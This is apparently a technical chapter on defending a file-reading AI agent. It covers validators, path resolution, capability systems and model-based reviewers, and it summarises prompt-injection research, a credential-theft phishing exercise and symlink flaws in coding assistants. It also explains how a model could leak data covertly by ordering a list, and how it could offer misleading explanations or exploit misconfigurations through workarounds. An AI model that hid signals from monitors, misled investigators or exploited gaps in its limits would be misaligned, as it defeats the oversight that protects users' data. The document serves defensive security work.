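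Detectors are separate programs, usually small models, that look for planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also reject many legitimate documents. Ana would have this problem with a note asking for a total to match payroll, which could easily be genuine. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

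Their attackers had advantages that Ana's invoice senders lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors received a confidence score after each attempt. An invoice sender may never see any result. But a determined sender could rent the same model, build a similar harness and practise on it. Keeping the design secret would help only a little. Attackers got past MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its tool calls, 76% of the time without knowing its design and 95% of the time when they knew it.

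Newer models are harder targets, at least for some automated attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two methods for training one model to attack another, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful attack on frontier models. It names GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI model, as one attacker that reportedly does succeed. People also continue to find attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers compiled 2,679 successful injections covering 41 harmful behaviours. They kept at most nine for each combination of model and behaviour, and some combinations had none. The total therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, but it shows that injections succeed across many kinds of agent task.

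*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a filter on a model's output with defences that rely on a model. An adaptive attacker eventually defeated every defence that relied on a model, the strongest after about 250 rounds, but the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker wrote to the model directly, so these figures may not apply to text hidden in files. They also measure leaks in the model's output, and the absence of a leak wouldn't prove that Ana's program never opened the payroll file.

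These results support David C's design advice more firmly than his prediction about the future. Training and detection are worth doing because they can lower the number of harmful proposals, and Ana should prefer a model that resists injection. But the evidence doesn't show that an outsider cannot cause a particular proposal, so her validator has to be safe even when an injection succeeds.

### A hostile request in the user's own words

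Even a perfect separation between instructions and data wouldn't help if the user supplied the hostile instruction. Anthropic tested this in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

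The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often phishing succeeds in general. It does show that the model offered almost no protection against that prompt. Anthropic's model-level defences checked for actions that departed from what the user wanted. Because the user had entered the request, reading the credentials matched the apparent intent, and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

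Sorting the context by source would fail for the same reason. Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, and the label "from the user" would have been accurate here because the employee entered the text. But the employee hadn't written it and probably hadn't considered every step.

Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment work against this kind of attack. The agent can't take credentials it can't read, and blocking outgoing connections stops the transfer whatever the user seems to want. A sound path check would protect Ana's SSH key from a pasted request, but it wouldn't protect the payroll file.

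The researchers later shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The prompt was written for a person to paste, but it had become planted text that an agent might find by itself. The team added a canary, a distinctive string that would show up if an agent picked up the message.

### Configuration that runs before consent

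An outsider's file can also cause harm without the model proposing anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review a change. The project contains a settings file that defines a hook, a command the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but it used to read the project's settings at startup, before asking. The hook therefore ran even if the developer would have said no. In the other two flaws, the harness also processed input from the folder before establishing whether the user trusted the folder.

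Anthropic fixed all three by ensuring that a project's configuration is not read or run until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections like requests from the internet.

These flaws matter because the validator examines only proposals. A hook that the harness runs at start-up never becomes a proposal, so even a perfect validator would miss it. B2 in Ana's diagram shows files entering the context, but if her harness also reads settings from the accounts folder, the diagram needs another arrow from the files to the harness. An unattended loop has no trust prompt, so she would do better to remove that arrow by loading settings only from a folder that outsiders and the program's own tools cannot change.

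### Unreliable or malicious

Designers who agree that proposals are untrusted still make different assumptions about the model. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source harness for agents that work on local files. They treat the model as an "unreliable decision-making component" that may misunderstand a policy or follow planted instructions, but not as malicious. They trust the enforcement code and the operating system, but don't regard instructions in ordinary language as a reliable security boundary. They do not aim to address attacks on a model's training, which would include a backdoor like MetaBackdoor.

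US agencies expect more skill from the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives voluntary advice, mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It tells developers to expect that SI agents ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI) "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A model trying hard to finish a task may use a gap because it helps, without any malice.

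The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies explain in a footnote that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. Among the five causes of Ana's payroll read, the workaround fits the definition best. A model error might fit if its effects were significant.

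The footnote doesn't explain the exclusion, but the next one suggests a reason. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. Existing guidance already covers attackers, so the agencies seem to have wanted a category for failures that don't involve one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its updated guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An investigator who finds planted text needs to trace its author, but one who finds a workaround needs to examine the model's training and the limits on its task.

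The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations harmed by agents. NSA's own announcement (NSA, 2026) is also looser, describing control incidents as involving significant actions "outside of the user's intent", which would include most injected actions. The narrower definition makes sense for a laboratory studying its model's behaviour, but Ana should not use it to decide which events to record. At 09:20 she knows only that the program proposed to read payroll. She can classify the cause after an investigation, which requires the log.

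Whether Ana assumes the model is unreliable or malicious makes no difference to a validator that ignores intent, because the claim about the SSH key already covers every proposal. Her assumption does affect how much she should worry about flaws she hasn't fixed. If exploiting a gap in the rules requires five unusual steps, an unreliable model might never find it by accident, but under the agencies' assumption, she should expect an agent to find it.

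The model could also use its proposals for covert signalling, which means hiding information in output that looks normal. Suppose it has read the payroll file and appends a list of 20 overdue invoices to the report. It can put them in 20! different orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is enough to encode 61 bits of information. A salary below 131,072 needs 17 bits, so the order alone could reveal three salaries to anyone who knows the code. The validator would accept the append as permitted, the accountant would find the list correct, and a filter that searches for salary figures would find none.

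A model that merely makes mistakes is unlikely to produce such a code, unless it follows planted instructions that describe one. A malicious model could produce one without instructions. The agencies include hidden communication channels among the things to remove after an incident, according to the National Law Review's summary of all ten practices. Ana can avoid the problem for payroll by keeping the file out of the program's reach, since the model can't encode what it has never read. For data the task does need, she could have ordinary code sort the list and standardize its wording, which would leave the model less room to hide a signal.

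The model's explanations raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the program's log contains the model's statement that it opened payroll to confirm a supplier's bank details. If Ana assumes the model is unreliable, the statement is useful evidence but may be wrong, as the false accounts in Zhong and colleagues' collection show. If she assumes the model is malicious, she has to allow for the possibility that it chose the statement to end her investigation. The agencies advise investigators to verify key facts with people and with models from a different family. They also warn that the output under review may contain an attack on the monitor, so a second model reading Ana's log could become a target.

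Ana can prepare for both possibilities by having the validator and executor write their own records of each proposal, the decision and the file actually opened. She can keep the model's explanation with these records as a lead to check, but the validator should never approve a read because of the reason the model gives.

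## The validator: deciding whether a proposed read is allowed

Ana's validator is a small example of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He required the monitor to run on every access, to resist alteration by anyone it restricts, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

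For Ana, "always invoked" means that the validator must approve every file before its contents reach the context, including each file a search opens. If the validator checks only the folder where a search starts, the search could follow a link out of that folder. A safer harness puts the check inside a single function that opens files and requires all other code to use that function.

"Tamper-proof" applies to the append tool, because that is the program's only way to write. The harness should use a fixed location for the report instead of taking one from the proposal, and it should check that location as carefully as it checks a read. If the report's file name became a link to the validator's rules, the next append would add text to the rules, and the operating system would allow it because Ana's account owns both files.

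Ana can also keep the validator small. The path check fits on a page, but it relies on a parser and the operating system's path-resolution code, so both are also part of the trusted computing base.

### The check, in order

1. Parse strictly. The proposal must be one well-formed request for one known tool, with a path that is text and contains no null character. The parser should also reject a request with two "path" fields, because the validator might use one and the executor the other.

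2. Reject unknown fields. A field that the validator ignores might still change what the executor does, for example by telling it to follow links.

3. Resolve the canonical path, which is the file's real location. The resolver follows the path one part at a time from the top of the disk. At a symbolic link it continues from the link's target, and at ".." it moves up from the folder it has actually reached. Most programming languages supply a function for this.

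4. Compare the result with the permitted folder, part by part. If the canonical path has parts c₁ … cₘ and the permitted folder has parts π₁ … πₖ, the path is inside the folder when m ≥ k and cᵢ = πᵢ for every i from 1 to k. The folder's own path must be canonical too, or the comparison may fail for files that really are inside.

5. Apply the remaining rules. Being in the right folder does not make a file suitable. Ana can exclude payroll, set a size limit and accept only regular files, which rules out pipes and devices.

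6. Refuse by default. If no rule allows the request, the answer is no. The answer is also no if the file does not exist, the resolver fails or the validator crashes.

7. Record the decision before anything runs. The log entry should include the request as it arrived, the canonical path, the deciding rule and the outcome.

The order of these steps matters, particularly in step 3. Some programs delete each ".." in a path, along with the folder name before it, and only then follow links. Suppose /home/ana/accounts/shared is a link to /mnt/office/2026. Such a program would turn /home/ana/accounts/shared/../prices.csv into a path inside the accounts folder, but the operating system follows the link first and opens /mnt/office/prices.csv.

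Hard links need their own rule. A hard link is a second name for the same file and has no target to resolve, so one in the inbox would look like an ordinary invoice even if the file's other name were in a private folder. The operating system counts each file's names, and Ana can refuse any file with more than one.

If the validator returns "not permitted" when a file outside the folder exists and "not found" when it doesn't, the model can use the difference to map Ana's home directory. Returning the same message in both cases prevents this, but the model may take longer to find a legitimate alternative if the message doesn't explain why the request failed.

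The validator approves a read based on the state of the disk during the check. A file can change before the executor opens it, so the executor has to handle such changes.

### Four requests

A common but faulty validator tests whether the text of the requested path begins with "/home/ana/accounts". The table compares that test with steps 3 and 4 for four reads the model might propose.

| Requested path | Canonical path | Text test | Steps 3 and 4 |
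|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/accounts/inbox/invoice-2207.txt | The same | Allows | Allow |
| /home/ana/accounts/inbox/../../.ssh/id_ed25519 | /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519 | Allows | Refuse |
| /home/ana/accounts-old/clients.csv | The same | Allows | Refuse |
| /home/ana/accounts/inbox/statement.pdf, a link | /home/ana/tax/2025.pdf | Allows | Refuse |

The text test allows all four. The validator needs to resolve the path and then compare it with the permitted folder part by part. Resolving the path before the text test would reject the SSH key and the linked tax return, but would still allow accounts-old, whose name begins with the same letters as the permitted folder. Comparing part by part rejects accounts-old, but without resolving the path it would still allow the other two.

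An email attachment can't normally be a symbolic link, but an archive, shared folder or software project can contain one. Ana's safest policy is to refuse every symbolic link in the inbox, because there is no reason for an invoice to be one.

### GhostApproval

Large companies have also made this mistake. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 disclosure by the security company Wiz, covers six AI coding assistants that mishandled symbolic links in projects. A file that looked like part of the project was a link to a file elsewhere on the developer's computer. Several assistants showed the link's name when they asked for approval, so the developer would approve a change to a project file while the assistant changed a different file, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in.

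| Assistant | What went wrong | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Changed the file first and then offered to undo it | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Showed the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Showed the link's path | Fixed in May |
| Augment | Read and wrote through links without asking | Acknowledged the report |
| Windsurf | Changed the file before asking | Acknowledged the report |
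| Claude Code | Showed the link's name | Rejected the report |

Most of the demonstrations involved writing to files, but in the one most like Ana's program, Augment followed a link and read a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project. It did this without showing a permission prompt, and revealed in the chat that it had found a key.

In several tests the model noticed the link. In one, Claude Code identified a file in its reasoning as a link to a settings file, but the approval prompt named only the link. The harness was responsible for resolving the path even when the model noticed the link. Wiz recommends resolving links before showing a prompt, warning when the real location is outside the project, and writing nothing until the user agrees.

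Anthropic objected that the case was outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder at the start of the session, and had then approved the edit. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, which a prompt that names the wrong file doesn't provide. Wiz notes that most vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability, but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Three of the six vendors had released fixes when Wiz published.

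It is unclear which version of Claude Code first included the fix. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz's summary lists 2.1.42 for Claude Code. The fix may also be incomplete. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news article from November 2026, reported a researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still hid a link's destination, although Anthropic had strengthened the command-line version.

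Anthropic's objection has some force when a developer chooses a project, looks through it and approves each change, but much less for Ana. She trusted her accounts folder once, but strangers add files to its inbox every day, and nobody is there at 09:14 to approve a read. Anthropic gives the relevant rule in its account of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work: a validator should resolve links before validating the path, because otherwise a link inside an authorised folder can lead out of it.

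### A file that no proposal requested

A correct path check protects only the code that calls it. Anthropic has fixed two flaws in which Claude Code checked one path while the operating system followed a link to another. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes* describes one of them, which let the agent read a file outside its intended scope. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.7.

In July 2026, Tego AI (2026), which sells security software for agents, reported the same mistake in a part of Claude Code that those fixes had not covered. A project can include an instruction file that imports other files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the imported files into the context at launch. Tego AI found that if an import pointed to a symbolic link, the loader followed it, even to a file outside the project. That file's contents then went to the model provider in the first request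 of the session.

The model had not yet produced any output, so the validator had no proposal to check. This was a failure of the "always invoked" requirement, and a perfect validator at B4 would not have prevented it. Claude Code had a separate dialog for imports from outside the project, but the dialog didn't appear because its code checked the link's name instead of its target.

Anthropic closed this report too, saying that accepting the "trust this folder" prompt already gives a project broad access. Tego AI accepts that Anthropic applied its threat model consistently, but disputes the model. It argues that one click can't separate permission to run a project's code from permission to send out an SSH key. Sometimes the user never saw the prompt for that project, because Claude Code carried over an earlier answer for a parent folder. Tego AI has a commercial interest in a wider threat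 model. But the dispute seems to be about who is responsible, since Anthropic did not deny the behaviour when it gave its reason for closing the report.

To avoid depending on either side's answer, Ana should search the harness's source for every place that opens a file, including the code that loads standing instructions, shows previews or restores an earlier session. If any of this code adds text to the context without calling the validator, her claim about the SSH key is false, however well the validator works.

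### Where permissions come from

A sound validator still needs rules, and Ana can get them in three ways. She can write fixed rules in advance, such as "allow the accounts folder, except payroll". These are easy to inspect, but they have to cover every task the program might perform, so they usually allow more than the current task needs. The harness can instead derive narrower rules from her request before it reads any files. It can also ask her to approve an extra permission when the existing ones are too narrow, but that only works if she is present and paying attention.

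Bouras and colleagues combine the last two methods in CapScope. They define a capability as a pair, Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the tool's arguments. A capability covers a proposal (t, a) when tool t has effect e and φ(a) is true. A read capability for one folder uses the test from steps 3 and 4:

φ(p) = within(canon(p), π)

Here canon(p) is the canonical path and π is the permitted folder. The harness stores the capabilities outside the context, and three rules govern them.

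Minting creates permissions by applying a trusted policy P to the trusted input I, which is the user's request and the names of the project's files. The policy returns a set of capabilities, C = P(I). In practice, a language model suggests the capabilities and ordinary code checks them. The harness adds C to the task's ceiling, D, which is the largest set of capabilities any agent working on the task may receive, then freezes D before any agent reads a file's contents. A user can approve an extra capability later, which counts as a new minting, but the model can't approve its own request.

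Derivation narrows permissions when one agent gives part of the work to another. From the requested set C′, the harness keeps only

C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : some c in D has c′ ⪯ c}

where c′ ⪯ c means that both have the same effect type and that c accepts every argument c′ accepts. An agent with access to a whole folder can pass on access to one file in it, but never the reverse.

Before every action, the system applies the invocation rule, which lets a proposal run only if the agent that made it holds a capability that covers it. Actions can't run under any other rule, so each one traces back to a minted permission.

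Minting is vulnerable in Ana's case because its input includes file names, and strangers name the files in her inbox. Bouras and colleagues did not evaluate instructions planted in file names. Ana's task is the same every day, so she can avoid the problem by writing the capabilities by hand.

### The CapScope experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope in 300 runs, using five small Python programs with one bug each. An orchestrator agent passed work to three others, which ran the tests, edited the code and checked the repair. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places, such as a README or the output of a test. It asked for an action that looked plausible but that the repair did not need. They ran each combination of task, place and arrangement three times.

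| Arrangement | Planted action ran | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed rules for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Rules derived from the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed rules blocked familiar dangers, such as access to SSH keys and commands that delete everything. They made almost no difference, because the planted actions were ordinary project work that no rule covered.

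Under CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from CapScope's refusals rather than the model's caution. In all three failures, the instruction was in AGENTS.md, a file that agents load automatically. The researchers give two explanations for the attacks that still succeeded: some permissions were wider than the work required, and planted text could influence how the orchestrator described a task and therefore which permissions it received.

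CapScope slightly reduced the number of completed repairs. Seven failed, but only two because the original list omitted a permission the repair needed. The effect on time was larger. Agents often repeated a refused request, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit.

The result may not apply to Ana's program, because CapScope's advantage over the shared rules came from giving different agents different permissions, and she has only one agent. Her program is closer to the arrangement where the planted action ran in 33 of 75 runs. To get more of the benefit, she would have to split the work between agents, so that the one that reads invoices can't append to the report.

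The experiment also provides little evidence about her main concern, whether CapScope can keep a file secret. The planted instructions were to write files or run programs, and every arrangement let agents read the project's files by default. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope is not a confidentiality mechanism, because a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. The experiment covered only one model and five short repairs.

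### Rules that depend on earlier calls

A validator that checks each proposal in isolation can't enforce rules like "at most once" or "only after a review". *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for such rules. In its main example, an agent may send a report to Alice only once, after removing the private fields, and must use the address from a designated directory.

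Agenra enforces the limit with a quota and counts each attempt against it before the tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, since the harness may be unable to determine whether the message went out. A history rule can require a review between a read and a later send. An origin rule requires an argument to come from a particular operation, so identical text from another source doesn't qualify. Ana could use a quota to limit how many times a day the program reads any one file, which would also limit how often it sends that file's contents to the provider.

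Quotas make rules harder to change safely, because widening a permission can block legitimate actions as well as allow forbidden ones. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an ordered list permits one deletion of B and then one deletion of A, so an agent can delete both. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again under the second permission.

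Agenra includes a checker that tests whether a revised policy still supports every sequence of calls the old one allowed. Of the 51 revisions the researchers wrote to test it, the checker approved all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising the sending quota from one to two breaks no existing workflow but allows a second message.

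Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of Agenra's core in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This is a strong way to meet the requirement that people be able to verify a monitor. The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and don't cover the Python code that translates requests for the core. An agent that can run arbitrary Python could also get past the boundary around that code. This last limit matters less to Ana because her program has four fixed tools and can't run code.

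A proof can't supply a rule that somebody forgot to write. When Shivakumar and colleagues left out the origin rule, their monitor allowed the agent to send Alice unrelated public text, because the policy permitted it. Ana has the same problem with the payroll file. Testing the validator won't reveal it, so she has to compare what the rules allow with what the task needs.

### Using a model as the validator

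Fixed rules can establish that last year's tax return is in the accounts folder, but not whether the model needs it to check invoice 2207. A second language model can judge whether a file is relevant to the task, and several systems use one to approve or refuse actions.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) works at a lower level than most defences. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program, so it can check what a tool does as well as what the agent asked for. In one test, a tool described as checking a software patch also deleted a system file without disclosing it. The agent's request looked harmless, so defences that examined only requests either missed the deletion or blocked so much that the agent couldn't work. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

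The validator settles most cases using a predefined list and a store of earlier decisions. For the rest, a model judges how necessary the system call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the call seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks that combined harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks. Without supervision, 338 attacks (99.41%) succeeded, and with AgentBouncer 36 (10.59%) did. In runs without attacks, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. Supervision added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task. One competing defence stopped roughly as many attacks, but agents under it completed hardly any tasks, with a success rate almost 72 percentage points lower.

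AgentBouncer meets the "always invoked" requirement better than a validator that sees only proposals, because even a startup loader has to make a system call to open a file. But Ana would have to extend it to cover the harness, because it supervises only what happens while a tool runs. Joos and Pradel's threat model also differs from hers in that they trust the model provider and allow the agent to read passwords and keys, provided that these never reach an untrusted destination. The system can also extend one approval to everything in a parent folder for the rest of the run, so a single mistake could expose many files, possibly for months in a program that never stops.

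Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code checks tool calls before they run. It catches about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. At that false-alarm rate, Ana's program would have about six legitimate proposals refused a day. Anthropic describes the reviewer as one layer of defence, used inside a sandbox rather than instead of one. Many users now rely on it because, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it is on for everyone on four subscription plans who hasn't chosen another setting.

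These figures don't show whether AgentBouncer or Anthropic's reviewer is better, since one set comes from constructed attacks and the other from agents exceeding their instructions. Both reviewers let some harmful actions through, and attackers have misled model-based reviewers by tailoring text to them.

A model also can't meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the monitor completely. The two methods still work well together if the model can only add refusals. Let R(p) mean that the fixed rules allow proposal p, and M(p) that the reviewing model does. The harness should run p only when

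R(p) and M(p)

are both true. A mistake by the reviewer can then block useful work or let through an unnecessary read within the rules, but it can't open the SSH key. If the reviewer could overrule a refusal by the fixed rules, the claim about the key would depend on a model again.

### The proposer's reasons

AgentBouncer's reviewing model receives the task, the tool call and the agent's explanation for it. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes all of the agent's explanations and the tools' output. Anthropic calls the result "reasoning-blind by design".

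Including explanations may help the reviewer refuse fewer legitimate requests, because programming tools often open files for reasons that aren't obvious. AgentBouncer's low rate of failed calls is consistent with this, although the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

The same model produces both the proposal and the reason for it, from the same context. If an invoice can steer the model into asking for the tax return, it can also steer the model into giving a convincing reason. Ana's claim has to hold for every output the model could produce, including every possible reason. If even one reason would make the validator approve a proposal, she has to treat that proposal as allowed.

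The validator can safely use the model's stated reason to refuse a proposal. For example, it can refuse a read it would otherwise have allowed if the model writes that it is opening the file because of an instruction in an invoice. To approve a read, Ana's validator needs only the tool's name, its arguments and the rules. Her harness can move any explanation into the log before the check begins. If one is still attached to the proposal, step 2 will reject it as an unknown field.

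## The executor: performing only what was approved

The validator's approval is useful only if the executor performs the same action, on the same file, once. Ana needs this guarantee at B5, and her program could break it in several ways. The harness might rebuild the request from the model's text after the check and pass on different arguments. Another program might replace the file before the executor opens it. The harness might also crash during an append, retry it on restart and write the same line to the report twice.

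### Ambient authority

Ana's executor runs under her account, and Linux grants or denies access to a file based on the account making the request. If Ana can open a file, the executor can too, whether the validator approved the read or a bug let it through. Like Hardy's compiler, the executor has ambient authority, so naming one of those files is enough to open it.

This means any mistake in the validator could expose anything Ana's account can access. If one unusual spelling of a path gets past the check, the same trick may work for her SSH key, browser profile and tax returns.

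The alternative is to give the executor an open folder instead of names to look up. When a process opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a handle (or file descriptor), a number that refers to the opened object itself. Renaming the folder, or putting another in its place, doesn't change what the handle refers to. If the executor could open files only through a handle to /home/ana/accounts, a request for the SSH key would fail even with the validator's approval. Even if the code always uses the handle, the process keeps its other privileges until the operating system removes them.

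### The gap between check and use

Suppose a supplier delivers statements through a shared folder that syncs into Ana's inbox, and the model proposes to read one of them.

| Time | What happens | Where the path leads |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:00.000 | The validator resolves /home/ana/accounts/inbox/statement.pdf and approves the read | A bank statement in the inbox |
| 09:14:00.002 | The sync program replaces the file with a symbolic link that the supplier created | Ana's tax return, /home/ana/tax/2025.pdf |
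| 09:14:00.003 | The executor opens the approved path | Ana's tax return |

The validator correctly approved the path, and the executor opened the path it received. The mistake was to pass a path between them, because a path can point to a different file by the time it is opened. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The supplier would need luck to redirect the path within a three-millisecond gap, but could try again every minute, and the gap grows to hours if a person has to give the approval. Checking the path again just before opening it shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

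To close the gap, Ana can change the order from check, open, read to open, check, read:

1. When the program starts, open /home/ana/accounts and keep the handle.
2. For each read, open the requested file relative to that handle, and have the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuse any path that leaves the folder.
3. Use the new handle to inspect the opened file. Confirm that it is a regular file with only one name and an acceptable size, and apply the remaining rules.
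4. If the file passes, read from the same handle, counting bytes up to the limit. Otherwise close it.

Opening a file before inspecting it discloses nothing, because none of its contents have reached the model's context. The executor never looks up the path again, so replacing the file at that path later has no effect. The executor should open the file in non-blocking mode in step 2, because otherwise a named pipe could hang it before the inspection.

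Linux has had a system call for step 2, *openat2(2)*, since version 5.6. According to its manual page, its "resolve" flags exist mainly to let trusted programs restrict how untrusted paths resolve.

| Flag | What the kernel refuses | Use in Ana's program |
|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Any path that leaves the starting folder at any step, and every absolute path | Stops ".." and links from leading to her other files |
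| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Any symbolic link in any part of the path | Enforces her rule that no invoice may be a link |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Special links, mostly under /proc, that can lead to a file a running program has open | Needed only if she permits ordinary links |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Any path that crosses into another mounted disk or folder | Stops a mount inside the accounts folder from widening access |

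RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks magic links too, but according to the manual this may change, so programmers should request that block explicitly. If something moves during the lookup and the kernel cannot confirm that a ".." stayed inside the folder, it returns an error and the caller may try again. Ana's executor can retry a few times and then refuse.

The standard C library on Linux has no function for openat2, so programmers have to make the system call directly. Older kernels lack the call, and if it is unavailable, the executor should stop instead of falling back to an ordinary open. The kernel's check can also have bugs. FreeBSD once had a similar flag with a bug that made it "effectively insecure", and version 13 replaced the flag.

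These flags leave some gaps. RESOLVE_BENEATH allows a hard link to a private file, because resolving the link never leaves the accounts folder. Only the count of names in step 3 catches it. RESOLVE_BENEATH also allows a path to cross into a mounted folder. RESOLVE_NO_XDEV prevents that, but it would also block Ana's shared folder if she had mounted it there on purpose.

A handle fixes which file the executor reads, but not what the file contains. Another program can rewrite the invoice during the read. Any check on the contents should therefore use the bytes already in memory, and the log should record a hash of those bytes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the bytes change.

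The search tool needs the same treatment for every file it opens. For the append tool, the harness can reopen the report through the guarded call before each append, so that new lines aren't lost when a sync program replaces the file. Many sync programs update a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. If the harness kept one handle open, that handle would then refer to the deleted version, and lines appended through it would disappear.

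### Approving one action, once

If one function opens, checks and reads the file, there is no separate approval to misuse. But larger systems often put the validator and executor in different processes, or hold requests until a person responds. The executor then needs proof that an approval is genuine and was given for the request it is about to carry out.

A common solution is a signed, single-use token. The validator computes

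tag = HMAC(k, task ‖ tool ‖ arguments ‖ expiry ‖ nonce)

where ‖ joins the fields in a format that shows where each one ends. HMAC is a function that combines a secret key k with a message to produce a short tag, which nobody without the key can feasibly forge. The nonce is a value that the validator never uses twice. The executor recomputes the tag, compares every field with the request, checks the expiry time and confirms that the nonce is new. It then saves the nonce to disk and performs the action.

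Saving the nonce before appending means a crash can lose an append but cannot repeat it. Saving it afterwards would risk a repeat instead. Losing an append is better, because the model can propose the line again in the next cycle and get a new approval. For reads, Ana can have the validator pass the open file handle with the token, which both Linux and macOS allow, so the executor has no path to look up.

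Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how much such tokens contribute. Their system had a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor working on a database of 1,000 email records. The Validator, which reviewed requests, was a language model, whereas Ana's is ordinary code. The Executor required a valid token and also independently checked whether a separate policy allowed the action. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

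One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything and held the signing key. When the Executor made no checks of its own, every unsafe action ran. When it made both checks, none ran, even though the attack had bypassed the review every time. The attack's design guaranteed that 100% bypass rate, because the fake Validator never called the model.

Safin and colleagues then tried each check separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The token alone gave no protection, because the attacker could sign anything. As they put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The separate policy alone stopped everything the two checks had stopped together. The researchers still expect tokens to help against attackers who lack the key, but they didn't test that.

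They also warn against reading too much into the zero. In the main runs, the policy came from the same labels used to score the tasks, so the result shows only that the Executor enforced the policy it had, not that the system could recognise an unsafe action by itself. They repeated the test with a hand-written policy that had no access to the labels and got zero again, but the same group had written both the policy and the tasks. Ana's executor could also score zero while reading the payroll file every day, because her rules permit it.

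Their other attack hid a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. No unsafe action ran, even without the Executor's checks, because the forgery made the Validator more likely to block actions. But the Validator also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed claims of prior approval cut this to 7%, though the forgeries were conspicuous and subtler ones might be harder to remove. An outsider may therefore be able to stop useful work without causing any harmful action.

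Having the executor repeat the permission check helps against a forged approval. But if the executor uses a copy of the validator's code, it will repeat the validator's mistakes. A limit that the operating system enforces is a better second check, because it uses separate code and applies to the action itself.

### Why a shell tool changes the design

Suppose Ana wants the program to handle scanned invoices and adds a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. A command can print the SSH key, overwrite a ledger or send a file over the network. Her rules for the read tool don't apply to any of these actions because the command runs a different program.

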